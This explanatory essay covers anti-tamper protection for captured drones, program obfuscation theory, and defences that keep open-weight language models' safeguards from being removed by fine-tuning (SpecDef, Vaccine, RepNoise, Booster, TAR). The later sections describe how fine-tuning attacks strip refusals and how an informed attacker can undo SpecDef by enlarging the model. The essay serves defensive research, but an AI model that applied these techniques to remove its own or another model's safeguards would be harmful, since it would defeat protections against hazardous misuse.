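The first was an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance aircraft that Iran captured in 2011 and showed on television with little visible damage. Iran said it had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. President Barack Obama publicly asked for it back. Iran later claimed to have reverse-engineered it, and *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (Stone and Jeans, 2026) reports that Iran then unveiled drones that appeared to draw heavily on its design.

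The United States has never published an account of what the RQ-170 was supposed to erase or destroy, so nobody can tell from public evidence whether a safeguard failed. The airframe survived. Iran also released video that it said came from the drone's memory. If so, some data survived too, but the claim came from a government that wanted to embarrass the Americans. The Iranian copies are weak evidence that Iran recovered data, because an engineer can measure the outside of an aircraft without reading any files from its computer. A drone that looks like an RQ-170 may also lack its sensors, its software or its ability to avoid radar.

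The second was a Dive-LD, an underwater drone built by the American company Anduril. Iran announced on 8 September 2026 that it had captured the drone in the Strait of Hormuz. In *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, Sutton (2026) identified it from details in an Iranian photograph, such as the shape of its rudders and the position of its flood holes. It is nearly six metres long and weighs about three tons. It has bays for different sensors, so its value to a captor depends heavily on what was in them, which Sutton could not tell from the photograph.

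The two governments give opposite accounts of the loss. A US Navy spokesman told Stone and Jeans that it was a defective older model that had not collected sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. Press TV's *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), from Iranian state media, suggested that the capture could expose advanced technology, navigation data and intelligence about the seabed. Each side has an obvious motive for its account. Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Stone and Jeans that Iranian engineers could certainly reverse-engineer the mechanical systems but that the software had built-in defences. He did not say what those defences were, and no public evidence shows whether they worked.

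A fault that stops a drone's motors may also cut the power to whatever erases its memory. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) reported that the Pentagon said the drone had malfunctioned more than a day before Iran announced the capture. Navy officials described it as "dead in the water". Iran's embassy in Ghana boasted on social media that the drone was still blinking when Iranians picked it up. If so, at least some of its electronics had power, but an embassy's joke is weak evidence.

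If the Navy's account is right, the Dive-LD was protected mainly by having little on board worth erasing. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* that Anduril designed it for contested waters, where its owner would have to accept the risk of losing it. An owner that accepts this risk does not need to build a perfect trigger, provided it strictly limits what it puts on board.

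### The model inside a Russian drone

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap mass-produced attack drone, hit a building near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. Its operators had launched it towards the petrol station and left onboard software to choose the exact target. The software ran on a Jetson Orin, a small computer module from the American company Nvidia, powerful enough to recognise objects in a camera image.

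Ukrainian investigators recovered unencrypted modules from this attack and from intact test drones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, they could examine the terrain images that the drone used to navigate and the code that listed the kinds of object it was trained to attack. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the wreckage contained no radio antennas. Without a radio, Russian operators could not have ordered the drone to erase anything.

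Both accounts rely on a New York Times investigation, which relied largely on Ukrainian officials. These officials had an interest in publicising the drone's behaviour, though their claim that they could read an unencrypted computer is unsurprising. There is no sign that Russia tried to protect the module and failed. The drone carried an explosive warhead, which a designer might hope would destroy the computer along with the target, but investigators still recovered hardware from the wreckage. Some of the readable modules came from intact drones, so the case does not show how much data usually survives an explosion.

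Encryption would have made the investigators' work harder. Russia could have encrypted the software and the model and had the drone erase the key on impact. If every drone carries the same model, however, an opponent needs to read only one. Suppose the erasure works in 99 of every 100 drones and the failures are independent. An opponent that collects 100 drones then has a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent, of finding at least one it can read.

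Replacing a stolen model with a new version would not help as much as changing the keys did after the EP-3 incident. A captured key is worthless once its owner stops using it, but a stolen model keeps working however many new versions its owner trains. The captor can run it, study its weaknesses or put it in its own drones.

Still, hardware protection makes sense for a model that only its owner has. This may soon matter much more than it did in the Molniya, which only had to recognise a few kinds of object. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, estimates that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. It also suggests that the leading American companies may refuse to let armed forces run their models locally in combat zones, because an enemy could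 steal the weights. A module that reliably erased its key on capture would remove part of that objection.

GovAI points out that open-weight models avoid many of these obstacles, and that the best of them are Chinese. But if the drone carried an unmodified open-weight model, the captor could download the same model even if the module encrypted its copy, detected the tampering and erased the key. Erasure would protect maps, target lists and any private fine-tuning, and it might hide which model the drone used. It could not protect the published weights, because they were not secret before the capture.

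### Why a published file cannot erase itself

If a developer imitated the module's defences by shipping the weights with a program that deletes the file when it detects suspicious fine-tuning, users could leave out the program as easily as they can leave out a filter. Some older file formats allow a weights file to carry instructions that run when someone opens it, but websites that host models treat this as a security hazard because attackers could use it to spread malicious software. A developer that used this feature to delete files from its users' computers could expect to be treated as an attacker too.

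The user also controls the power. A tamper sensor in a captured radio can keep running on its own battery, but a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it. Researchers have tried to get around this by building a kind of trigger into the weights, training models to fail when someone alters them. Even if this works, it ruins only the copy that the attacker was altering.

Encryption doesn't help either, because a user needs the unencrypted weights, or the key to them, to run the model. If the developer gives everyone the key, it can't erase all the copies. It could instead keep the weights encrypted and let them run only on trusted hardware that holds the key, but that would be a different kind of release, because users could no longer freely copy and alter the model. The EP-3's crew could zeroize 16 devices because the keys inside were still secret and the crew still had the devices.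 A developer that has published a model's weights can't do the same, because the weights are no longer secret and other people have copies.

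## Obfuscation of devices, programs and model weights

If a captured missile fails to erase its software, obfuscation can still help keep the secret. Obfuscation means rewriting or building something so that it works the same but is harder to understand or change. Encrypted software is useless until it is decrypted with a key that the captor lacks, but obfuscated software runs as it is, so the captor needs only enough time and skill to understand it.

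Designers often use both encryption and obfuscation, because a processor has to decrypt software before running it, and a captor may be able to read the decrypted copy from memory. Obfuscation protects that copy, but its strength is much harder to state than that of encryption. A cryptographer can count the keys an attacker would have to try, but there is no similar way to calculate how long a good engineer would need to understand obfuscated code.

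### Chips and embedded software

Huber and Scott give the example of a thin, opaque coating on a chip's silicon that an opponent cannot etch away. Anyone who tries to extract or dissect the circuit underneath will probably damage it badly. A chip's designer can also make the circuit misleading by using components that look identical under a microscope but do different things, or by adding wires that do nothing.

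Programmers obfuscate the software inside a device in much the same way. They strip out meaningful names, break simple operations into convoluted ones and add instructions that have no effect. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; the full version of a 2001 conference paper) reprints an extreme example, the winner of a 1998 contest for unreadable code. The program translates between text and Morse code, though this is very hard to tell from reading it.

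Software companies use such methods too, often to stop customers from modifying games. *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014) describes most practical obfuscation as "roadblocks" that slow reverse engineers down until they give up. In *Obfuscation* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compares it to the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by the same number of places, and attackers regularly break both.

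Armed forces can accept protection that only delays an adversary, provided the delay is long enough. Huber and Scott measure protection in years. They question whether a programme that spends $50 million on development should pay another $10 million for five years of protection, but they would find ten years for the same price much more attractive in a larger programme. They also see little sense in protecting a custom chip that commercial products will match in three to five years.

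Such estimates are hard to check. Huber and Scott call many anti-tamper techniques "fragile", because they are much easier to defeat once an opponent knows which one protects an item, and they recommend layering several. In an essay on obfuscation, Barak calls this kind of protection "fuzzy security", in which an inventor makes vague claims for a method, an industry adopts it, a hacker breaks it, and the inventor adjusts it and hopes for the best. Inventors often keep such methods secret. Testing gives little assurance, because testers mostly behave like ordinary users rather than hackers.

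The essay is about commercial software, whose owners may want protection indefinitely, while a missile's designer needs only some years of delay. But a designer who does not know what the obfuscation guarantees cannot tell whether it will last for years or only weeks.

### The ideal black box

Cryptographers wanted a precise guarantee from obfuscation, ideally that a program's code would reveal nothing its holder could not learn by feeding it inputs and watching the outputs. Such a program is called a virtual black box. If a missile's software met this standard, a captor who read it off the processor would learn no more than they could by testing it from the outside.

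Barak and colleagues define the ideal as follows. An obfuscator *O* turns a program *P* into a program *O*(*P*), which computes the same function without becoming impractically larger or slower. For every efficient attacker *A* who reads *O*(*P*), there must be an efficient simulator *S* that can only send inputs to *P* and see the outputs, and yet

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*<sup>*P*</sup> = 1]| ≤ *ε*.

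Here *A* and *S* each output a guess at the answer to the same yes-or-no question about the program, with 1 meaning yes. The margin *ε* must shrink faster than one over any power of the program's length. This requirement is modest because the obfuscator has to hide only the answers to yes-or-no questions, but Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet it for every program.

Their proof starts with two programs. The first, *C*, returns a secret *β* if its input is the password *α*, and zeros otherwise. The second, *D*, runs any program it is given on *α* and returns 1 if the result is *β*. Somebody who holds obfuscated copies of both can feed *C* to *D* and get 1, without understanding the code of either. Somebody who can only query them has no copy of *C* to feed to *D*, and would have to guess the password. If *α* is 128 bits long, guessing it is practically impossible, so to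 that person *C* looks exactly like a program that always returns zeros. Somebody with the code can therefore learn a fact that queries wouldn't reveal, however thoroughly the obfuscator scrambled the code.

Barak and colleagues merge *C* and *D* into one program, with an added input bit that selects which to run. If the program accepts only inputs of a fixed length, its obfuscated version may be too long to serve as its own input, so they need further cryptographic tools to handle this case. The result is a family of programs whose original source code anyone can quickly reconstruct from any equivalent program, but not from queries alone. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or is allowed to introduce occasional errors.

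A vendor therefore cannot keep a promise to turn any program into a black box. But the theorem leaves open whether a designer can protect a particular program. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) mentions simple kinds of program that cryptographers have turned into black boxes. One kind responds to a single input and ignores all others, as a password check does. Simplicity alone is not enough, however, because some very shallow circuits are also impossible to turn into black boxes, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept.

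Even if a captured missile were a perfect black box, its captor could still fire it. The captor could also put it on a test bench and try one jamming signal after another to find those that worked.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. If someone obfuscates one of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one it was. For example, one programmer might compute (*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> and another *x*<sup>2</sup> + 2*x* + 1. The obfuscated version would not reveal which formula the programmer used, although anyone could still work out what it computed.

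This guarantee does not specify any secret that will stay hidden. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017), a survey, points out that an obfuscator could meet the guarantee by converting every program into a table of its outputs. The table would hide how the programmer wrote the program but might expose everything else. It would also be impractically large, with 2<sup>128</sup> rows for a program that takes a 128-bit input.

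An efficient obfuscator of this type is the best possible in the sense that anything an attacker can learn from its output, they could also learn from any other equivalent program of the same size. It still cannot hide a secret that every version of the program reveals.

Cryptographers spent about twenty years looking for an efficient method of obfuscating programs. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), by Jain, Lin and Sahai, bases one on mathematical problems that cryptographers have good reason to think are hard. The method is efficient only in a technical sense, and no one can run such a scheme on a useful program. Vitalik Buterin calls the running time "galactic" and puts it at more than *λ*<sup>10</sup>, where *λ* measures how hard the scheme is to break. Since *λ* is normally at least 100, the running time is normally more than 10<sup>20</sup> steps.

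Researchers are working on two faster approaches, both with weaker evidence of security. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026) describes diamond iO, which relies on new and little-tested assumptions about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Diamond iO is still too slow to run. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes local mixing, which adds junk to a program's circuit and repeatedly swaps small pieces for equivalent ones. No proof reduces its security to a well-studied mathematical problem. Its designers hope to make it trustworthy by repeatedly attacking and repairing it, as cryptographers did over three decades with hash functions, which produce digital fingerprints. They hope to use AI to shorten the process to a few years. Buterin calls this a "wild and risky bet", given how many earlier attempts to hide keys inside software have failed.

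The assumptions behind a scheme can also weaken after publication. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, a type that several encryption standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, judged the attack far beyond practical reach and noted that Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices. The assessment did not cover obfuscation, but even well-studied assumptions can weaken, and diamond iO's have been studied much less.

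Progress on indistinguishability obfuscation does not make black-box obfuscation more achievable either. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, then the stronger black-box kind is impossible for many common cryptographic programs whenever the attacker may have some related information in advance, as a captor usually does.

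### From programs to weights

A model's weights are unreadable even without obfuscation, but this does little to stop tampering. An attacker has to find a check in an ordinary program before disabling it. To fine-tune a model, the attacker only has to supply examples, from which the training algorithm calculates which way to shift each weight.

A true black box could stop users of open weights from leaving out a filter. The developer would write a single program that checks each request and passes only the acceptable ones to the model, then publish it in obfuscated form. Users could get nothing from its code beyond the filtered answers, so they could not separate the model from the filter. The theorem of Barak and colleagues does not settle whether anyone could obfuscate this particular program.

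Running an obfuscated large model would currently take too much computation to be practical. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. If obfuscation turned each of these into 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> a second would need more than 400,000 years per word. The filter would also still make mistakes, and users could not fine-tune the model.

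Obfuscation can also mean making something harder to change, which may be a more realistic aim for weights. A developer could rewrite the weights before publishing them so that anyone can still read and run them, but fine-tuning no longer works properly.

### Spectral deformation

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called spectral deformation, or SpecDef. It leaves the model's outputs unchanged but alters how the error responds when training shifts the weights.

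A training step changes the weights from *w* to *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the slope of the error and *η* is the learning rate. The slope is accurate only close to the current weights, so if it changes quickly, a step with a large *η* will overshoot. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes, so high curvature forces the attacker to take small steps.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let *a* and *b* be their distances from their best values, and let the error be ½(*La*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>), where *L* is the curvature in the direction of *a*. One training step with learning rate *η* multiplies *a* by 1 − *ηL* and *b* by 1 − *η*. If *η* is larger than 2/*L*, *a* grows with every step and training diverges. With *L* = 1, a learning rate of 1 brings both weights to their best values in one step. With *L* = 10,000, a safe learning rate is 1/10,000, and *b* takes about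 6,900 steps to halve.

For a whole model, *L* is an upper limit on the curvature in any direction. Rosati and colleagues use a standard result for plain gradient descent with *η* = 1/*L*. To bring the slope down to a small value *ε*, a sufficient number of steps is

*k* ≥ (*Ld*/*ε*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *d* is the distance from the starting weights to a point where the slope is zero. Doubling the curvature quadruples this number. If the error surface has a simple bowl shape, the best method that uses only slopes needs about √(2*Ld*<sup>2</sup>/*ε*) steps to bring the error within *ε* of its minimum. That number rises more slowly with *L*, but it still rises.

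These formulas give numbers of steps that are certain to be enough, but they do not prove that a particular attacker will need that many. The case for the slowdown, which Rosati and colleagues describe as provable, therefore depends heavily on the experiments.

SpecDef raises the curvature by changing the singular values of the weights. The weights in one layer of a model form a matrix, which stretches the list of numbers passing through it by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove that the model's greatest curvature has a lower bound proportional to the largest singular value of a chosen matrix. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a big number, *α*, and adjusts the model elsewhere so that the outputs stay the same. The developer does this once, before release. It took less than 15 seconds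 for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Users who only ran the model would hardly notice the change. Even with *α* at one billion, scores on standard tests moved by no more than a point.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. Another method had already made the model unlearn hazardous biology, cutting its score on a test of that knowledge to about 20 per cent. The researchers then acted as attackers, fine-tuning the model to try to raise the score above 60 per cent. Without SpecDef, this took between 20 and 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With *α* at 10,000, the model collapsed within about 20 steps in every run and never relearned the material. Collapse was defined as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

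The attacker in these tests did not succeed by fine-tuning more slowly. A normal learning rate wrecked the model, and a tiny one would have had no effect, because computers store each weight to a limited number of digits and very small changes are lost in rounding. Ten earlier defences, including anchoring defences that train a model to resist later fine-tuning, each failed the same test at some learning rate.

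SpecDef did less well against fine-tuning meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Some runs avoided collapse at *α* = 10,000, and every run failed only when *α* was raised to one million. Small values of *α* can even help the attacker by speeding up training. With gpt-oss-20b, 1,000 was too low but 10,000 was enough. Three training methods designed to cope with curvature did not get around the defence once *α* was high enough.

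The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after an earlier method had trained it not to produce nudity. Fine-tuning brought nudity back in about 119 of 205 images. An earlier defence reduced this to 62, and SpecDef reduced it to none. A broken generator would also score zero, so this is evidence that the attack failed, but not that the attacked model was still usable.

SpecDef's biggest practical drawback is that it blocks all fine-tuning. A hospital could run the protected model but not adapt it to its own images. Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods mainly where there is no adversary, for example to stop people from accidentally removing safeguards. SpecDef would do that only by keeping those people from getting a working fine-tuned model at all. The researchers suggest that a later version might block only some kinds of training data.

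### What an informed attacker has to pay

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own method. Let *M* be the largest singular value in any layer of the protected model. An attacker who understands the defence can reduce it to

*M*<sup>1/*k*</sup>

by making the model roughly *k* times larger. With *M* at one million, a model three times as large brings the value down to 100, and one six times as large brings it down to 10. If the developer squares *M*, the attacker only has to double *k*. The developer cannot keep raising *M* forever either, because the usual number formats stop at about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. By the same formula, a *k* of 39 would bring even that number below 10.

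The proof covers feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through the layers in one direction. Rosati and colleagues extend it to common modern designs under further technical conditions. A companion theorem extends the limit well beyond SpecDef. It assumes that the inputs have a maximum size and that the functions between the layers do not amplify numbers or bend too sharply, which is at least approximately true of most models. Under these assumptions, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, so any defence that relies on unlimited curvature is open to the same attack.

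The researchers tried the attack on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model with 360 million weights. Without protection, ten steps of fine-tuning undid its safeguards. They then applied SpecDef to all its layers, which by itself more than doubled the size of the model that honest users would also have to run. To undo the protection, the attacker had to make the protected model about four times larger when *α* was 100,000 and about ten times larger when it was ten million. In the most demanding case, the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds and memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which is within the capacity of many gaming computers.

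The attack would be harder to carry out on a large model. If memory use rose by the same factor for a model that fills 140 gigabytes, the attacker would need about 800 gigabytes, which means renting or owning a server with many specialised chips. That would stop a hobbyist, but Rosati and colleagues say it would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. A single well-equipped attacker could also post the unlocked model for everyone else. Developers cannot count on the defence staying secret for long, because anyone can examine the published weights.

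The theorem does not rule out every way of slowing fine-tuning. A developer might try to start the attacker's training in a region of bad solutions that it cannot escape, or to move the weights far from any harmful solution. Rosati and colleagues reject the first idea because such regions are rare and hard to find, and the second because earlier attempts did not work. These are good reasons to doubt both approaches, but they do not prove that either is impossible.

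For security against a determined attacker, they recommend looking for methods that do not depend on the speed of training. One suggestion is hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running. Another is functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn the result of one chosen calculation on encrypted data and nothing else. Functional encryption is also one of the main building blocks of the obfuscation schemes that are still too slow to run.

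## Training models to resist harmful modification

Spectral deformation stops the hospital's fine-tuning along with the attacker's. An anchoring defence is training done before release that is meant to stop later fine-tuning from making the model harmful, while still allowing fine-tuning for other purposes. It corresponds to "impede" in the Pentagon's policy because it is intended to make tampering harder.

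*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can use all three kinds. A developer that publishes weights can only act before fine-tuning, so it has to prepare the model for attackers it will never observe.

### Harmful loss and capability loss

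Researchers measure an attack's progress by the model's loss, its error in predicting text. Take a harmful request *x* and an answer *y* that complies with it, made up of *n* tokens (words or parts of words). The loss of a model with weights *w* on this pair is

−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*<sub>*w*</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *p*<sub>*w*</sub> is the probability the model gives to the next token of the answer, and the sum runs over all *n* tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7. If it gives every token a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9.

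*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) compares defences using two averages of this kind. Harmful loss, *L*<sub>h</sub>(*w*), is the average over many harmful requests with compliant answers. Capability loss, *L*<sub>c</sub>(*w*), is the average over tasks that measure general ability. An attacker wants both to be low, because a model that complies with every request but writes nonsense is useless.

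Let *w*<sub>*T*</sub> be the weights after *T* steps of the attacker's fine-tuning. The defender wants to publish weights *w* for which *L*<sub>c</sub>(*w*) is low and *L*<sub>h</sub>(*w*<sub>*T*</sub>) stays high for every *T* the attacker can run. Ordinary refusal training raises harmful loss at *T* = 0, but a few steps of fine-tuning bring it down again.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) uses four conditions for a successful defence. Resistance means that an attack takes more training steps than the attacker can run. Stability means that the protected model is about as good at harmless tasks as the original. Generalisation means that the defence also works against harmful examples the defender did not use, and trainability means that other people can still fine-tune the model on harmless data. All four matter because it is easy to meet some by giving up the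 others. For example, a file of random numbers would be very resistant but unusable as a model.

### Refusals that survive a disturbance

As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the layer's activations. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests and measured how far its activations moved on its original safety examples. The more harmful examples the fine-tuning data contained, the further the activations moved and the more often the model gave unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that this drift was probably why the model stopped refusing. The evidence is a correlation, but it suggested that a model could be defended by training it to refuse even when something disturbs its activations.

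Their method, Vaccine, looks for weights that solve

min<sub>*w*</sub> max<sub>‖*ε*‖ ≤ *ρ*</sub> *L*<sub>s</sub>(*w*, *ε*).

Here *L*<sub>s</sub> is the loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers, *ε* is a disturbance added to the activations, and *ρ* is the maximum size of that disturbance. The inner part of the formula finds the disturbance that most weakens the refusals, and the outer part finds weights that keep the loss low despite it.

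Each training step runs the same examples through the model twice. The first run finds *g*, the direction in which moving the activations would increase the loss fastest. The worst small disturbance is then approximately

*ε* = *ρg*/‖*g*‖,

a push of size *ρ* in that direction. The second run adds this push to the activations and updates the weights so that the model gives the safe answer anyway.

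A hypothetical model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero. Ordinary training might stop when the score reaches 0.2. Training with *ρ* = 1 would continue until the score stayed positive after a push of 1, so it might end at 1.2. If fine-tuning lowers the score by 0.5, only the first model stops refusing. If it lowers the score by 2, both stop.

The main tests in 2024 used Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights. The researchers acted as a customer of a fine-tuning service and submitted 1,000 examples, most from a harmless task and the rest harmful. When 5 per cent of the examples were harmful, the model trained to resist harmful fine-tuning gave unsafe answers to 42.8 per cent of new harmful requests, compared with 52.6 per cent for a model given ordinary safety training. The resistant model's average accuracy on the harmless task was about one percentage point lower,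 and its safety training took twice as long.

This is a modest improvement, and it shrank to 3.4 points when 20 per cent of the examples were harmful. Both models were also quite unsafe to begin with. Even when the customer submitted no harmful examples, the model with Vaccine gave unsafe answers 42.4 per cent of the time. The experiments do support looking for the worst disturbance, since random disturbances large enough to make a clear difference to safety badly damaged the model's accuracy.

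*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) keeps the same idea but saves memory by disturbing only some of the layers. VAA, the method in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025), concentrates on the safety examples that fine-tuning makes a model forget much sooner than others. These are largely the same examples in different models. VAA reduced harmful scores by an average of 12.4 per cent compared with ordinary safety training.

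LoX, from Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, needs no further training at all. It subtracts the weights a model had before safety training from those it had afterwards, which shows how safety training changed the model. It then finds the few directions that account for most of this change and moves the weights further along them:

*w*<sub>LoX</sub> = *w*<sub>before</sub> + Δ + *α* × Proj<sub>*k*</sub>(Δ).

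Δ is the change that safety training made to the weights, Proj<sub>*k*</sub>(Δ) is the part of that change in the *k* main directions, and *α* sets how much further LoX moves the weights in those directions. In the main experiment, *k* was 6 and *α* was 1.25, so the change in those directions became 2.25 times as large. If safety training moved a weight from 0 to 1 in one of these directions, LoX would move it to 2.25, and fine-tuning that pushed it back by 1 would no longer cancel the safety training.

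After fine-tuning on purely harmful examples, harmful requests succeeded 9 per cent of the time with LoX and 63 per cent without it. Another attack still succeeded 42.3 per cent of the time with LoX, down from 84.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems worked almost as well as without LoX. Perin and colleagues attribute these results to LoX moving the model's weights to a point where small changes affect its safety less.

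### Removing harmful representations

Vaccine strengthens a model's tendency to refuse but leaves its harmful knowledge in place. RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising*, tries to make that knowledge unusable. The paper builds on earlier evidence that a model's activations still contain well-organised information about harmful text even after safety training. An attacker only has to teach the model to use that information again.

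RepNoise minimises a loss with three parts:

*L* = *L*<sub>harmless</sub> + *α* × *L*<sub>noise</sub> − *β* × *L*<sub>h</sub>.

The first part is the model's prediction loss on harmless text, and reducing it keeps the model useful. The middle part measures how far the activations for harmful text differ from random noise, and training reduces that difference. The last part is the loss on harmful text, with a minus sign so that training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The numbers *α* and *β* set how much each part counts.

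The noise term matters because a model can do badly at predicting harmful answers while most of its layers still represent them well. Training might change only the last few layers, which fine-tuning can quickly repair. If the activations in every layer look like noise, the later layers receive no information they could use to produce harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues support this with a theorem about how likely training is to reach a harmful solution, but it relies on a simplified approximation of training, so the experiments are the better evidence.

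In the RepNoise experiments, the attacks fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on either 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates. An automatic classifier scored how harmful the model's answers were. The original model scored 0.05 before the attacks and between 0.47 and 0.74 afterwards. With RepNoise, the scores after the attacks were between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, scores reached 0.77, so increasing the model's loss on harmful answers was not enough by itself.

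The protected model's scores on seven standard tests were within two points of the original's. It also learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. For each of five categories of harm, including crime and violence, the researchers left that category out of the defence's training data and then attacked with examples from it. No score in these attacks rose above 0.14.

Two further experiments support the idea that RepNoise works by changing the model deeply. Freezing the first ten layers during the defence's training removed the protection, while freezing most of the last dozen made almost no difference. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a request was harmful. It was less accurate on the model with RepNoise than on the original, and attacking the protected model did not restore the missing information.

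Rosati and colleagues reported that stronger attacks could still defeat RepNoise and said it should not count as a comprehensive defence. All the categories of harm in the test came from the same dataset, and switching to harmful questions from another source could break the protection. This is a serious weakness for a published model because attackers choose their own examples.

### Simulating a future attacker

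A third family of defences prepares a model for tampering by attacking a copy of it during training and adjusting the original weights according to how the attacked copy behaves. Vaccine and RepNoise prepare a model without carrying out such an attack.

Booster does this with a single step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, a paper by the group behind Vaccine, add a penalty to ordinary safety training:

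*L*<sub>s</sub>(*w*) + *λ* × [*L*<sub>h</sub>(*w*) − *L*<sub>h</sub>(*w*′)].

Here *w*′ is the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, and *λ* scales the penalty. If the step would cut harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.5*λ*. Training therefore favours weights for which such a step reduces harmful loss only slightly.

A model can resist harmful fine-tuning even if its harmful loss is relatively low at release. In one experiment, a model with ordinary safety training started with a high harmful loss that fell sharply under attack. The model trained with Booster started with a lower loss, but that loss fell slowly and was the higher of the two after 2,000 steps.

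Booster reduced the share of unsafe answers from 33.7 to 8.3 per cent when a tenth of a customer's 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. With 2,500 examples, a tenth of them again harmful, the share was 50.9 per cent with Booster and 75.3 per cent with ordinary safety training. Huang and colleagues call this rise in unsafe answers with more harmful data "the common weakness of the alignment-stage solutions", meaning defences that act before fine-tuning. Training with Booster also took about three times as long as ordinary safety training.

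*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates a much longer attack. The researchers designed TAR for published weights and assumed that an attacker could do anything to the model within a reasonable computing budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. They excluded attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since they could train their own model.

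The researchers made separate protected versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They first gave each version an ordinary safeguard that made the model's activations on hazardous text random, much as RepNoise does. Because fine-tuning could easily undo this safeguard, they then put each version through 750 rounds of tamper-resistance training, each with an inner and an outer loop.

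The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the current model for 64 steps. The program picks each attack at random from a small set, and most of these attacks use text from the hazardous subject.

The outer loop plays the defender. At intervals along the 64 steps, it tests the attacked model on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not seen. It works out which change to the weights would have made the attack less successful, then goes back to the weights from before the attack and applies that change to them. The same update also preserves general ability by training on ordinary text and keeping the activations on that text close to their earlier values. In symbols, TAR looks for

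min<sub>*w*</sub> *λ*<sub>1</sub> × E[*L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*w*))] + *λ*<sub>2</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*w*),

where *L*<sub>TR</sub> measures the attack's success, E is the average over the simulated attacks, *L*<sub>retain</sub> measures the damage to general ability, and the two *λ*s weight these aims.

Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would affect the result of 64 training steps would take far too much computing, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in each weight. Suppose a weight starts at 5, the attack moves it to 3, and the attacked model would have been less dangerous at 3.1. TAR then changes the original weight from 5 to 5.1. This is an approximation, because an attack that started from 5.1 might shift the weight by a different amount.

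The defence depended heavily on the choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub>. Rewarding high entropy, which means predictions that are as uncertain as possible, worked better than maximising the attacker's loss. When the goal was to maximise loss, the model learned to make it explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 tokens, so its entropy is highest, at log 128,256 or about 11.8, when all of them are equally likely. With the entropy goal, the defence eventually held back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

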